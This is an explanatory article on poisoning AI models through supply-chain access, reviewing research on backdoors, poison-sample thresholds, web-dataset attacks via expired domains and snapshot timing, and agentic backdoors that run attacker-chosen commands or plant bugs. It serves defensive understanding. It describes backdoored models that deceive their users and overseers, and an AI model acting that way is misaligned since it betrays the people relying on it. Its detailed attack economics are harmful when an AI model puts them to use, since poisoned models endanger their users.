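# How supply-chain access lets attackers poison AI models during training

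## What an AI supply chain contains and what a training-time attack is

An AI supply chain is everything a developer gets from others to build and run a model: data, other models, software, hosting, and the labelling of examples. A training-time attack changes a model's behaviour by altering what goes into its training, rather than what someone types into the model later. Supply-chain access is the ability to alter data, a model or software that a developer gets from someone else. Attackers can use this access to carry out a training-time attack, but they also use it for other purposes and can sometimes carry out a training-time attack without it.

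Engineers have decent tools for checking the supply chain of ordinary software. Those tools work less well on models because, as Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, a person can read the logic in a training script or a configuration file, but a model's behaviour is stored in its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. A model with 13 billion weights is, on disk, little more than a list of 13 billion numbers, and nobody can read the list and find where the model learned to write insecure code. An engineer who compares two versions of a script line by line can see what changed, but one who compares two sets of weights learns that they differ and almost nothing about what the difference does.

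### The inputs to one language model

Suppose a company sets out to build a coding assistant. It starts with pre-training, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of mostly public text and code. Given the first half of a sorting function, for example, training nudges the weights until the real second half becomes a likelier guess. Very little of this material is the company's own. A crawler fetches web pages and public code, so anyone who can publish a page can offer text to the model. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that such a source can change at any time, with no new version number to warn its users, and that the change flows into the dataset unless the collecting software recorded the state of the source on the day. (Carlini and colleagues built their study of web-scraped datasets around this weakness.)

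The size of training datasets makes the problem worse. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples that underlies the image generator Stable Diffusion. This was a failure of screening, not necessarily an attack on a model. But the instances made up about two in every ten million samples, and an attacker's samples could be hidden in a large dataset in the same way.

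The company may also license data from a vendor, such as a news archive or a cleaned collection of code. A contract gives the company someone to complain to, but it does not necessarily show how the vendor cleaned the data or when the vendor changed its method.

The next stage is post-training, which uses smaller, selected data to shape how the model behaves. For example, one annotator writes a good answer to a question about a loop that never ends, another marks the better of two answers, and an automatic grader scores the model's attempts at programming tasks. Much of this data is private, but outsiders still help produce it. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS, 2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI, notes that developers of private datasets often hire outside labelling services, and that an attacker can poison a dataset by changing the labels there.

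Once the assistant is on sale, its users also supply training data. Cesarano and Monperrus describe software that records requests, answers, ratings and indirect signals, such as how heavily a user edited an answer, and sends them back for further training. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting models from hidden tampering, outline how an attacker could abuse this by repeatedly coaxing the model into the answers they want and giving those answers a thumbs-up.

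A smaller company would probably skip pre-training and download a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights, from a repository of published models and datasets such as Hugging Face. It then inherits whatever the first developer's training put into those weights. It might also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the larger model behaves. As *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) observes, a malicious adapter can change the model's behavior without altering the base weights, so a check of the base model alone would miss it. The tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model processes, is another component that people download without much thought.

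All of these steps run on software packages, most of which the company did not choose. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects that organisations use in production, covering the whole path from data collection to serving answers. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. With indirect dependencies included, the set grows to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. I read these figures as a measure of how much software there is to keep track of, since some packages, such as one that draws monitoring charts, may never touch the training data.

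The supply chain also includes hosting, which covers rented processors, cloud storage for datasets and checkpoints, and the repositories. One repository, Hugging Face, suffered an intrusion in July 2026. Some developers also outsource the training itself, and *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) lists an untrusted training provider among the possible sources of a backdoored model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), official guidance on supply-chain risk, also includes specialised hardware and its drivers and firmware in the supply chain.

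Provenance is the record of where an item came from, who changed it and how. For a file of code in the training set, a full record would name the project that published it, the date of the crawl, the filter it passed and the script that trimmed it. Cesarano and Monperrus found that current software keeps only partial records of this kind. A finished model is built from many sources, often across several organisations, and existing record formats don't represent that well.

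### Poisoned data, malware and hostile text

Data poisoning means placing harmful samples in training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. An attacker might publish many code examples that answer a common request with a subtly unsafe function, hoping that a model trained on them will suggest that function to its users. Some poisoning aims to create a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, called the trigger, appears. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that writes sound code for nearly everyone but plants exploitable bugs when the surrounding files look like an American contractor's. The trigger in this example is a style of code, which a tester would be unlikely to try on purpose.

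News reports often use "poisoned model" to mean a model file containing ordinary malware, which is different from a model poisoned during training. Some file formats store instructions for rebuilding the model alongside its numbers, and a computer runs those instructions when it opens the file. In February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face whose files could run an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them. This load-time malware attacks the computer, and the model itself may behave normally.

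Malicious code and backdoors require different defenses. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends file formats that hold weights but cannot execute code, which protects against code that runs when a model is loaded. These formats do not stop a backdoor, because it is part of the weights and is stored along with them. A malware scanner also misses backdoors, since it can correctly report that a file is free of malware even when the model in it has learned to misbehave.

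The name is also used for a third thing, hostile text that a finished model reads. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an assistant opens a web page or an email and follows instructions there that its user never gave. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) sorts 284 attacks on AI agents by what causes the harm, and puts prompt injection, implanted backdoors and compromised supply-chain components in separate classes. Under its rules, two attacks that arrive in the same file count as different if one relies on the model obeying text and the other on a computer running code.

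One way to distinguish these attacks is by what someone would have to clean up afterwards. Load-time malware requires cleaning the machine. For prompt injection, removing the text may be enough, although an agent that saved the text in its memory can keep acting on it in later sessions until somebody deletes it. A poisoned model keeps its behaviour even if the poisoned samples disappear from the internet, because training has already changed its weights.

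Official documents do not always distinguish between these. The Australian Signals Directorate discusses prompt injection in its entry on data poisoning, where it also cites unnamed research that found around 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. That figure is hard to use without knowing which of these events the respondents had in mind.

A case in Banerjee and Aarne has a similar difficulty. They report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code projects, that DeepSeek used those projects to train its R1 model, and that users could then get around the model's safety guardrails. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. This is poisoning only if the text was in R1's training data. A model that looked up the same projects while answering could behave in much the same way with its weights unchanged, and an outsider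 would struggle to tell from the answers which had happened.

At least one technique falls between the categories. In July 2026 MITRE added an entry for tampering with the templates and settings that are distributed in the same file as the weights and assemble the text the model receives. Someone who alters a template can add hidden instructions to every later conversation. This doesn't change the weights or require a vulnerability in the computer, so it is neither poisoning nor malware in the usual sense.

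### How ATLAS separates access from poisoning

ATLAS organizes attacks by tactic, the attacker's goal at a given point, and by technique, the method used to reach it. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics in rough order, from first research on a target to final damage. The technique "AI Supply Chain Compromise" belongs to the third tactic, Initial Access. MITRE describes it as getting into a system by "compromising the unique portions of the AI supply chain", and lists data, models, AI software, hardware, stores of packaged software and the tools that AI agents use.

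"Training Data Poisoning" comes under Persistence, the sixth tactic, which covers ways of keeping a foothold. It fits there because the learned behaviour can outlast the poisoned data. In the current wording, attackers "manipulate data used for training or fine-tuning an AI model" to influence how it behaves. The entry replaced MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, which covered only changing data or labels to plant a weakness for later use. The new entry also covers tampering with user feedback or with how data is collected, and poisoning that only makes a model worse. Malware in a model file has its own entry, "Embed Malware".

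Attackers don't have to carry out the tactics one at a time or in the order listed. If the input is a public web page, editing the page gives the attacker access and poisons the data at once, and the attacker never enters the developer's systems. MITRE allows for this by recognizing that poisoned data can come in through the supply chain or from an attacker already inside the training pipeline.

Supply-chain access and training-time attacks need separate names because either can happen without the other. Early in 2026, attackers compromised a component in the automated process that builds LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to model providers, and published a malicious release. Cesarano and Monperrus report that the release stole cloud credentials and other access keys. This was serious supply-chain access, but its known use was theft. The stolen credentials might well give access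 to someone's training data later, but that would be a further step. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), anyone who finds an AI server left open to the internet can similarly choose to steal the models on it, tamper with them or use up the owner's computing power. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that criminals who want money would often choose tampering, because stealing weights or demanding a ransom pays better and takes less skill.

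Poisoning without supply-chain access is mostly done by insiders. An employee who prepares post-training data can add samples to it directly, and may also know which filters the samples have to pass. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about a model swap, in which someone trains a poisoned copy elsewhere and replaces the real weights with it. The swap is a training-time attack on the next model if the company trains further from the swapped checkpoint. Otherwise, if the company just releases it, the attacker has changed the product but not the company's own training.

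### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity by what the attacker gains. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, while subversion makes it serve the attacker. A company that wants a rival's coding assistant to fail at long tasks would use sabotage. An intelligence service that wants the assistant to insert bugs in certain companies' software would use subversion, and would need the assistant to stay good enough that people keep using it.

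Sabotage tends to show up in the tests of ability that developers run anyway, and Banerjee and Aarne consider it fairly easy to detect. They sort subversion into three grades. Systematic political bias is the easiest to find because it appears in answer after answer, so an evaluator only has to keep asking questions. A backdoor is harder to find because it can stay inactive in every test that lacks its trigger. The worst, in their view, would be a sophisticated secret loyalty, where a model works towards the attacker's goals across many situations, without a trigger, and hides that it is doing so. They judged that models at the time of writing could not yet do this. They leave open whether poisoned pre-training data could ever produce it, since an outsider has little control over what survives filtering.

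Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that an attacker might use the same method to create a crude backdoor or a secret loyalty. The difference is the capability of the model that learns from the poisoned data. So the grades describe outcomes, and a defender who finds suspicious samples cannot always tell from them which outcome the attacker intended.

Their view of who could carry out these attacks is more open to question. They treat pre-training data as open to outsiders and post-training data as largely closed to anyone without inside access, except for user feedback. MITRE's remark about hired labelling services suggests a second exception, possibly a large one. A contractor who writes or ranks examples has no account on the developer's internal systems, but produces some of the data that most directly shapes the model's behaviour.

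## From access to a changed model: the steps and the amount of poison needed

Poisoning a model takes several steps, and a failure at any of them stops the attack. The attacker has to gain write access to some input and place samples there. A developer then has to collect the samples, keep them through filtering, and train on enough of them for the model to learn the behaviour. The behaviour has to survive any later training, and if it is a backdoor, something has to trigger it in use. These steps are the same for a contractor who writes training examples and a stranger who posts comments on a programming forum, although the contractor works much closer to the model and most of what the stranger writes will never reach one.

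### How weak provenance helps the attacker

Suppose an attacker wants the coding assistant to recommend an unsafe function. The ability to post comments on a web page may be all the access they need. The crawler copies the comments along with the page, so the developer gets text from a respectable site without knowing who wrote it. The attacker can also edit a page after someone has checked it, or buy an expired domain that a dataset still lists.

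Some datasets are only lists of links. A developer who downloads the text at a link can't tell that it has changed unless the list gives a cryptographic hash of the original text beside the link. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes.

Filtering can also help the attacker by making training text harder to trace. Software strips the menus from each page, deletes some lines, removes duplicates and may have another model rewrite what is left. If nobody records these changes, an investigator who finds a suspicious paragraph in the training set can't trace it to a page or look for other text that came from there. A company that downloads the finished checkpoint has even less information, because it gets the weights without their history. Unverified authors are a problem again when the model is in use, because if the attack needs a trigger,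 the attacker can put it on a web page that the assistant reads.

### Estimating the poison count

A simple model multiplies the losses along the way:

m = N × c × f × s

N is the number of samples the attacker places, c the share of those the developer collects, f the share of collected samples that survives filtering, and s the share of survivors the developer uses in training. Their product, m, is the poison count, the number of poisoned samples that reach training. The model learns the behaviour only if m reaches a threshold, which depends on the behaviour and on how the developer trains the model.

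Suppose the threshold is 250 samples and, using invented shares, the crawler picks up half of what the attacker places (c = 0.5), one in ten of those passes the filters (f = 0.1), and the developer trains on everything that remains (s = 1). The attacker then needs to place 250 / (0.5 × 0.1 × 1) = 5,000 samples for an average of 250 to reach training. If each sample survives or fails independently, an attacker who places exactly 5,000 will fall short about half the time. Placing around 5,650 would raise the chance of reaching the threshold to about 97%.

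The factor s is easy to overlook. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained their models on 100 billion tokens (the pieces a tokenizer produces), about 5% of the dataset they drew from. An attacker who had poisoned that dataset would have an s of 0.05 and would need 100,000 poisoned samples instead of the 5,000 in the illustration. Developers can also raise s by giving a source extra weight, as they often do with Wikipedia. A model may then train on the same article several times, and the formula doesn't show whether a repeated sample counts as much as a new one.

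*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text posted as comments on public web pages would get into training data. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most or all of the text in several large training datasets, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they worked on stored copies, replacing existing comments with their own short questions and answers. Text extraction kept 71.9% of these. Of the pages where the new text survived extraction, 5.5% passed the filters for form, language and quality. Multiplying the three shares gives a success rate of about 0.13% for an attacker who tries pages at random.

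In the formula, c is 0.719 and f is 0.055, so 250 poisoned samples in training would take about 6,300 comments on pages that accept them. An attacker who didn't first check which pages accept comments would have to attempt roughly 190,000. Graf and colleagues consider numbers of this order well within the reach of automated commenting software, but their estimate probably understates how many comments an attacker would need. It counts every page with a detected comment system as open, although moderators or spam filters would stop some posts. It also starts from pages that the crawler had already fetched, and ignores the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment is posted.

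The same method gave a very different result for automated advertisements, which also let outsiders put text on other people's pages. None of the ads' main content appeared in the extracted text, so c was zero and placing more ads would not help an attacker.

Filtering rates for ordinary web text vary a good deal between pipelines. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes rule-based filters that remove 76% of the pool and an English-language filter that removes another 2.5%, leaving about a fifth. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a set of filters modelled on an earlier dataset leaves 13% of the text. The same paper reports that pre-training was surprisingly resilient to low-quality data, but a developer who filtered less for that reason would also raise f for attackers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that among pages that pass the language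 check, 33.2% survive the filters of the dataset FineWeb and 46.8% survive those of an older dataset, C4.

Poison may pass the filters at a higher or lower rate than ordinary text. The formula fails here because it assumes that filters drop each sample independently, while documents from a single attacker tend to look alike. In the illustration, 2,500 samples reach the filters. If one rule accepts or rejects the whole batch, and the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of having written it in a form that passes, then either all 2,500 samples get through or none do. The average is still 250, but nine in ten attackers get no samples through.

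*Anti-AI in the Wild* tested the filters on Poison Fountain, a body of poison text that mostly looks like technical documentation. One rule removed it, but the same rule also removed 2,000 genuine documents of similar length from seven open-source projects. The rule matched the documents' format rather than anything harmful in them, so a developer shouldn't count it as a defence against poison. With documents from two other attacks, the same family of rules accepted the poisoned versions more often than the clean ones, because the poison made short pages longer or replaced a curt refusal with a fluent answer.

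### The 250-document experiments

The threshold of 250 poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work, including that of Zhang and colleagues, assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training datasets.

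They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for making the best use of a given amount of computing power, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They chose this low-stakes backdoor partly because they could measure it in a model that had only been pre-trained.

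The team measured perplexity, which is roughly how unexpected each token in a text is. They compared the text a model wrote after 300 ordinary prompts with the text it wrote after the same prompts plus the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as visible damage. At the end of training with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, none of the attacks worked. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

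The larger models in this experiment were also trained on more clean text, so comparing them with the smaller ones can't separate the effect of size from the effect of clean text. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times with different random starting points, which made 72 models. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned documents in the training text, regardless of the amount of clean text. "Near-constant" allows some variation. In the curves published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 poisoned documents took effect latest in the smallest model, where the final effect was about half that in the two largest.

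In a second set of experiments, they trained checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German after a trigger. This is a subtler change than producing gibberish, since the model must still write sensibly. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, and the outcome again depended on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share. But a model learns in batches, updating its weights after each one, and when a batch contained many poisoned samples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the switch. The researchers suspect that the number of updates involving poisoned samples also matters.

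One test trained checkpoints from early, middle and late in Pythia's pre-training on batches containing only poisoned samples. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches, regardless of how much clean text they had already been trained on. At 1,024 samples a batch, that is around 4,000 poisoned samples, so even within this study the number needed is not always 250.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Here they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The success rate hardly changed. They fitted a curve to the results:

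success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned samples. On this curve, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned samples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The researchers warn that many other equations would fit about as well, so the exact form means little, but the weak dependence on n is plain in the raw results too. When they taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German, between 50 and 90 samples brought the success rate above 80% for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

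The learning rate, which controls how far each update shifts the weights, affected the threshold much more. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering it from the highest to the lowest value tested raised the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90. An outside attacker cannot choose or see this setting, so they would have to place extra samples to be safe.

### Why a fixed number makes access more important

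Large datasets offer no protection by themselves when an attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents. A few hundred documents could come from one blog or one folder in a vendor's delivery, and a bigger dataset gives the attacker more places to put them. If the attacker instead needed to poison 0.1% of the data, size would offer some protection, because they would have to supply a billion tokens for every trillion tokens of clean text.

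It also makes spot checks nearly useless. Suppose the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model were divided into documents of 1,000 tokens each. A reviewer who read 100,000 of them at random would have about a 9% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones, and would then have to recognise it.

Anthropic argues that the result helps attackers less than it seems to, because their main difficulty was always getting any material into the training data. It adds that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could simply make the page bigger. This second argument is doubtful, because if it matters that the poison appears in separate training updates, one enormous page may not be as effective as 250 ordinary ones. These experiments did not test this.

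The first half looks right. The commenter in the study by Graf and colleagues needs thousands of comments because almost none of them reach training. For someone who can add files to a dataset after the filters have run, c and f are close to 1, so about 250 samples are enough. If the threshold is fixed, the number of samples an attacker must submit depends mostly on the quality of the access.

### Larger models and more harmful behaviour

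The largest model in the 250-document experiments had 13 billion weights, so they don't show that a small number of samples can poison language models "of any size", which is how Banerjee and Aarne read the result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that frontier models are much larger, and that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data.

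Longer training is also untested. Souly and colleagues trained on at most 40 tokens per weight, and only their two smaller model sizes got that many. Based on figures from Zhang and colleagues, a full training run on their dataset would use about two trillion tokens, or nearly 300 per weight for a model with seven billion weights. That much clean text might weaken the backdoor. There was no sign of this with the hundredfold increase in the fine-tuning tests, but fine-tuning is a different setting.

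Harder behaviours seem to need more poison. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent quietly use one of its tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with four billion weights, the researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. Success showed no steady trend with the share of poison, which supports Souly and colleagues' main point. But no backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

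*SilentCall* also found an upper limit on the amount of poison. Clean examples teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent, so if the poison outnumbers them, the model misbehaves without the trigger and a tester can easily catch it. This limit restricts attackers who poison a small fine-tuning set, but it hardly matters in pre-training because clean text is so plentiful.

The behaviour an attacker wants to teach the model also affects how easily the poison can be filtered out. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues simulated this step, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims kept their meaning. The 250-document result used gibberish, so its poison is one of the easiest kinds to remove before training. False claims in good English are harder to filter out,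 as Zhang and colleagues had expected two years earlier.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of model size by keeping the dataset the same and varying the model. They used 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, and fine-tuned each for five passes over 5,000 examples, of which between 0% and 2% were poisoned. They tested three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile commentary about one politician, and code that was safe or vulnerable depending on a date in the request.

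Larger models generally learned more from the same poison. For harmful requests, the score rose by 0.063 for each unit of the logarithm of model size, with a standard error of 0.020. If this is the natural logarithm, a model ten times larger would gain about 0.15 more on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect for political bias was smaller but also statistically significant. The effect for the code backdoor was 0.024, with a p-value of 0.13, and could be due to chance. Even at 2%, the dataset had only 100 poisoned examples, far fewer than the tool-using backdoor in *SilentCall* required, which may have been too few to show a trend.

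In one family, Google's Gemma 2, the larger versions learned less than the smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest version may be unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma 2, the effect of size becomes significant for the code backdoor as well, but a result that depends on leaving out a family after seeing its results is weak support for a general rule. Bowen and colleagues also trained small LoRA adapters rather than all of the weights, and they did not test shares of poison below 0.5%, which is thousands of times the share in the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

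The two studies are reasonably consistent. If larger models learn more from each sample, this could offset the extra clean text they are trained on, and the number of poisoned samples needed would stay about the same. Souly and colleagues offer this explanation, but neither study tests it directly.

### What survives later training

A pre-trained model goes through a lot more training before anyone uses it. Souly and colleagues continued to train their German-switching Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor faded slowly. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, for reasons they could not explain. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too. Further clean training quickly stopped this, which helped the attacker by making the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

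Backdoors weakened more in fine-tuning. When the poisoned examples came before the clean ones, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. The team also imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the same process cut it to close to zero for Pythia. But this training directly targeted the planted behaviour, which a developer can't do without knowing what the backdoor does. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that lasts through realistic post-training.

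Zhang and colleagues had made the first attempt at that in 2024. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data for models of up to seven billion weights, then post-trained the models on clean example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect. In two of them, a trigger made the models produce gibberish or repeat their private instructions. The third needed no trigger and made the models favour a chosen product or a false fact. The gibberish attack lasted even when only 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens, was poisoned. Ordinary safety training overwrote the fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests. This may be because safety training directly teaches models to refuse such requests, although Zhang and colleagues also suspect that their models were too weak to learn the pattern in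 the first place.

In an earlier experiment on "sleeper agents", Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training could fail to remove a backdoor, especially from larger models. As Zhang and colleagues note, those backdoors were inserted by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, so the experiment is weaker evidence about an outsider who can only reach the pre-training text.

The most worrying result so far is in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The post-training was clean and had three stages: example answers, preference pairs, and practice on tasks with checkable results. With a trigger present, the largest agent ran a command the attacker had chosen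 on 92.0% of test prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

Hu and colleagues used a generous measure, giving the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counting a success if any one of them included the command. Their 92.7% is therefore not comparable with success rates from a single try. An agent that included the command in only 8% of independent tries would reach about the same score. They argue that a real agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success, which is a fair defence of the measure for this kind of harm.

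They also tested much smaller amounts, and the largest model still showed some effect at 0.0005%. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250-document experiments. An amount of poison that reliably produces gibberish may therefore also produce some harmful actions, but the success rate at that level was only "positive", and similar token counts don't imply similar numbers of documents.

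Hu and colleagues gave every model the same data, so their test isolates the effect of size. Success after all three stages rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew, which supports Bowen and colleagues. Graf and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They planted a preference for one company over another in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, and before post-training the effect was roughly the same at every size. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million weights kept less than 15%.

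The two results may be compatible. A planted preference has no trigger, so ordinary post-training can gradually remove it as related subjects come up. Clean data never contains a secret trigger, so training on it does little to remove the behavior the trigger sets off. The ranges of model size tested also barely overlap. Running both attacks through the same training would settle the matter, but nobody has done so yet.

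Most of this evidence covers only the later steps of the chain. Three teams (Souly et al., Zhang et al. and Hu et al.) put the poison straight into the training data, so c and f are 1 by design. Graf et al. estimated the earlier losses, but trained their models on controlled doses rather than on the poison that survived those losses. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on all three direct-insertion studies, so the agreement among those studies is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

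The last step is the trigger, and the attacker's choice of trigger made a large difference. Hu and colleagues compared a rare string, which somebody would have to plant where the agent will read it, with ordinary text that occurs naturally on the intended victim's machine. In the largest model, the rare string worked on 10.5% of prompts and the ordinary text on 92.7%. An attacker who uses ordinary text needs no access once the model is in use, and a defender who screens the agent's input for strange strings would find nothing. The usual tests wouldn't help much either. Before post-training, the largest poisoned models scored 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean model of the same size scored 58.3%. The finished agents never ran the attacker's command on a set of ordinary command-line requests without the trigger.

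## Web-scraped datasets: pages that change and edits timed to a snapshot

Someone who posts comments on random pages can't be sure that the comments will reach a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cases where an attacker can know in advance which page a developer will download, or when. Both follow from the way people publish web datasets. Their measurements date from 2022 and 2023, and they revised the study in 2024.

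### Lists of addresses and snapshots

The maintainers of many image datasets publish only a list of web addresses, each with a caption or a label, and users have to download the pictures from the original sites. They do this partly because the pictures can take up too much space to share easily (those in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes) and partly because distributing other people's photographs raises copyright and privacy problems. People still work with such lists. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding part of Incidents1M, a set of photographs of disasters and accidents, from a file of links because copyright and bandwidth kept the dataset's makers from sharing the images.

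Carlini and colleagues describe a dataset as a list of web addresses, each paired with a caption for the picture at that address. A developer downloads the pictures some time after the maintainer collected the list, and trusts that each address still returns the picture the maintainer saw. But the list fixes only the addresses and captions, so whoever runs a site at the time of the download decides what picture to send.

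Other datasets come as snapshots. A curator copies each page at time t_i and gives everyone the same copy, so later changes to the page make no difference. Wikipedia and Common Crawl both work this way. Here the developer trusts that each page was in good order at the moment of copying. On Wikipedia, volunteers undo bad edits, but they need some time to notice them, which Carlini and colleagues call Δ. If the attacker edits the page at time t̂_i, the bad text gets into the snapshot when

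t_i − Δ ≤ t̂_i ≤ t_i

The attacker has to edit the page shortly before it is copied, so that nobody undoes the edit first. Even if volunteers remove the text from the live page five minutes later, it stays in the snapshot permanently.

The attack on lists is called split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address. The attack on snapshots is called frontrunning because the attacker edits the page just before the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues assume the attacker has little skill or money, has no inside knowledge, and can't change the captions or add addresses to the list.

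### Buying the domain behind an address

The easiest way to control an old address is to buy its domain name. The holder has to pay to renew the name, and if the payments stop, anyone else can register it and answer requests for every picture the old site hosted.

The maintainer's quality checks can't catch this, because they ran at t_i and the new picture arrives at t_i′. LAION-400M's makers, for example, had used a model to drop images that didn't match their captions. A developer who reran this filter after downloading would probably remove some of the crudest substitutions.

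To see how many addresses were vulnerable to this, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They then calculated how much of each dataset someone could control with $1,000 by first buying the domains that hosted the most images per dollar. The table also includes three datasets released after the first version of the study. The shares in its last column are minimums.

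| Dataset | Released | Size (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
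| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% |

Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but COYO-700M is an exception. On the day it was released, someone could already have taken control of 0.1% of it by buying $1,000 worth of expired domains. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the first domains to expire.

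Far fewer links point to expired domains than are dead. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found about 10% of LAION-5B's links dead. In the three lists that make up LAION-5B, between 0.29% and 0.55% of images were on expired domains. Most dead links presumably point to domains that still have owners, who have deleted or moved the image. An attacker can't buy those domains, so a count of dead links greatly overstates the exposure.

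Control of a small share was cheap. At July 2023 prices, 0.01% of LAION-400M cost at most $60 a year.

### Who was downloading, and whether anyone had attacked

The attack only affects people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domain. A developer who downloaded LAION-400M in 2021, for example, is not affected by a domain that changed hands in 2023. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each one, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged the requests from August 2022. They returned an error message instead of an image, so nobody's dataset changed.

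The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from crawlers that weren't downloading the datasets. The team counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the team's images for that dataset, sent requests to all six domains, and made at least half of its requests for images in the dataset. For CC-3M, these rules reduced the count from 2,401 internet addresses a month to 64.

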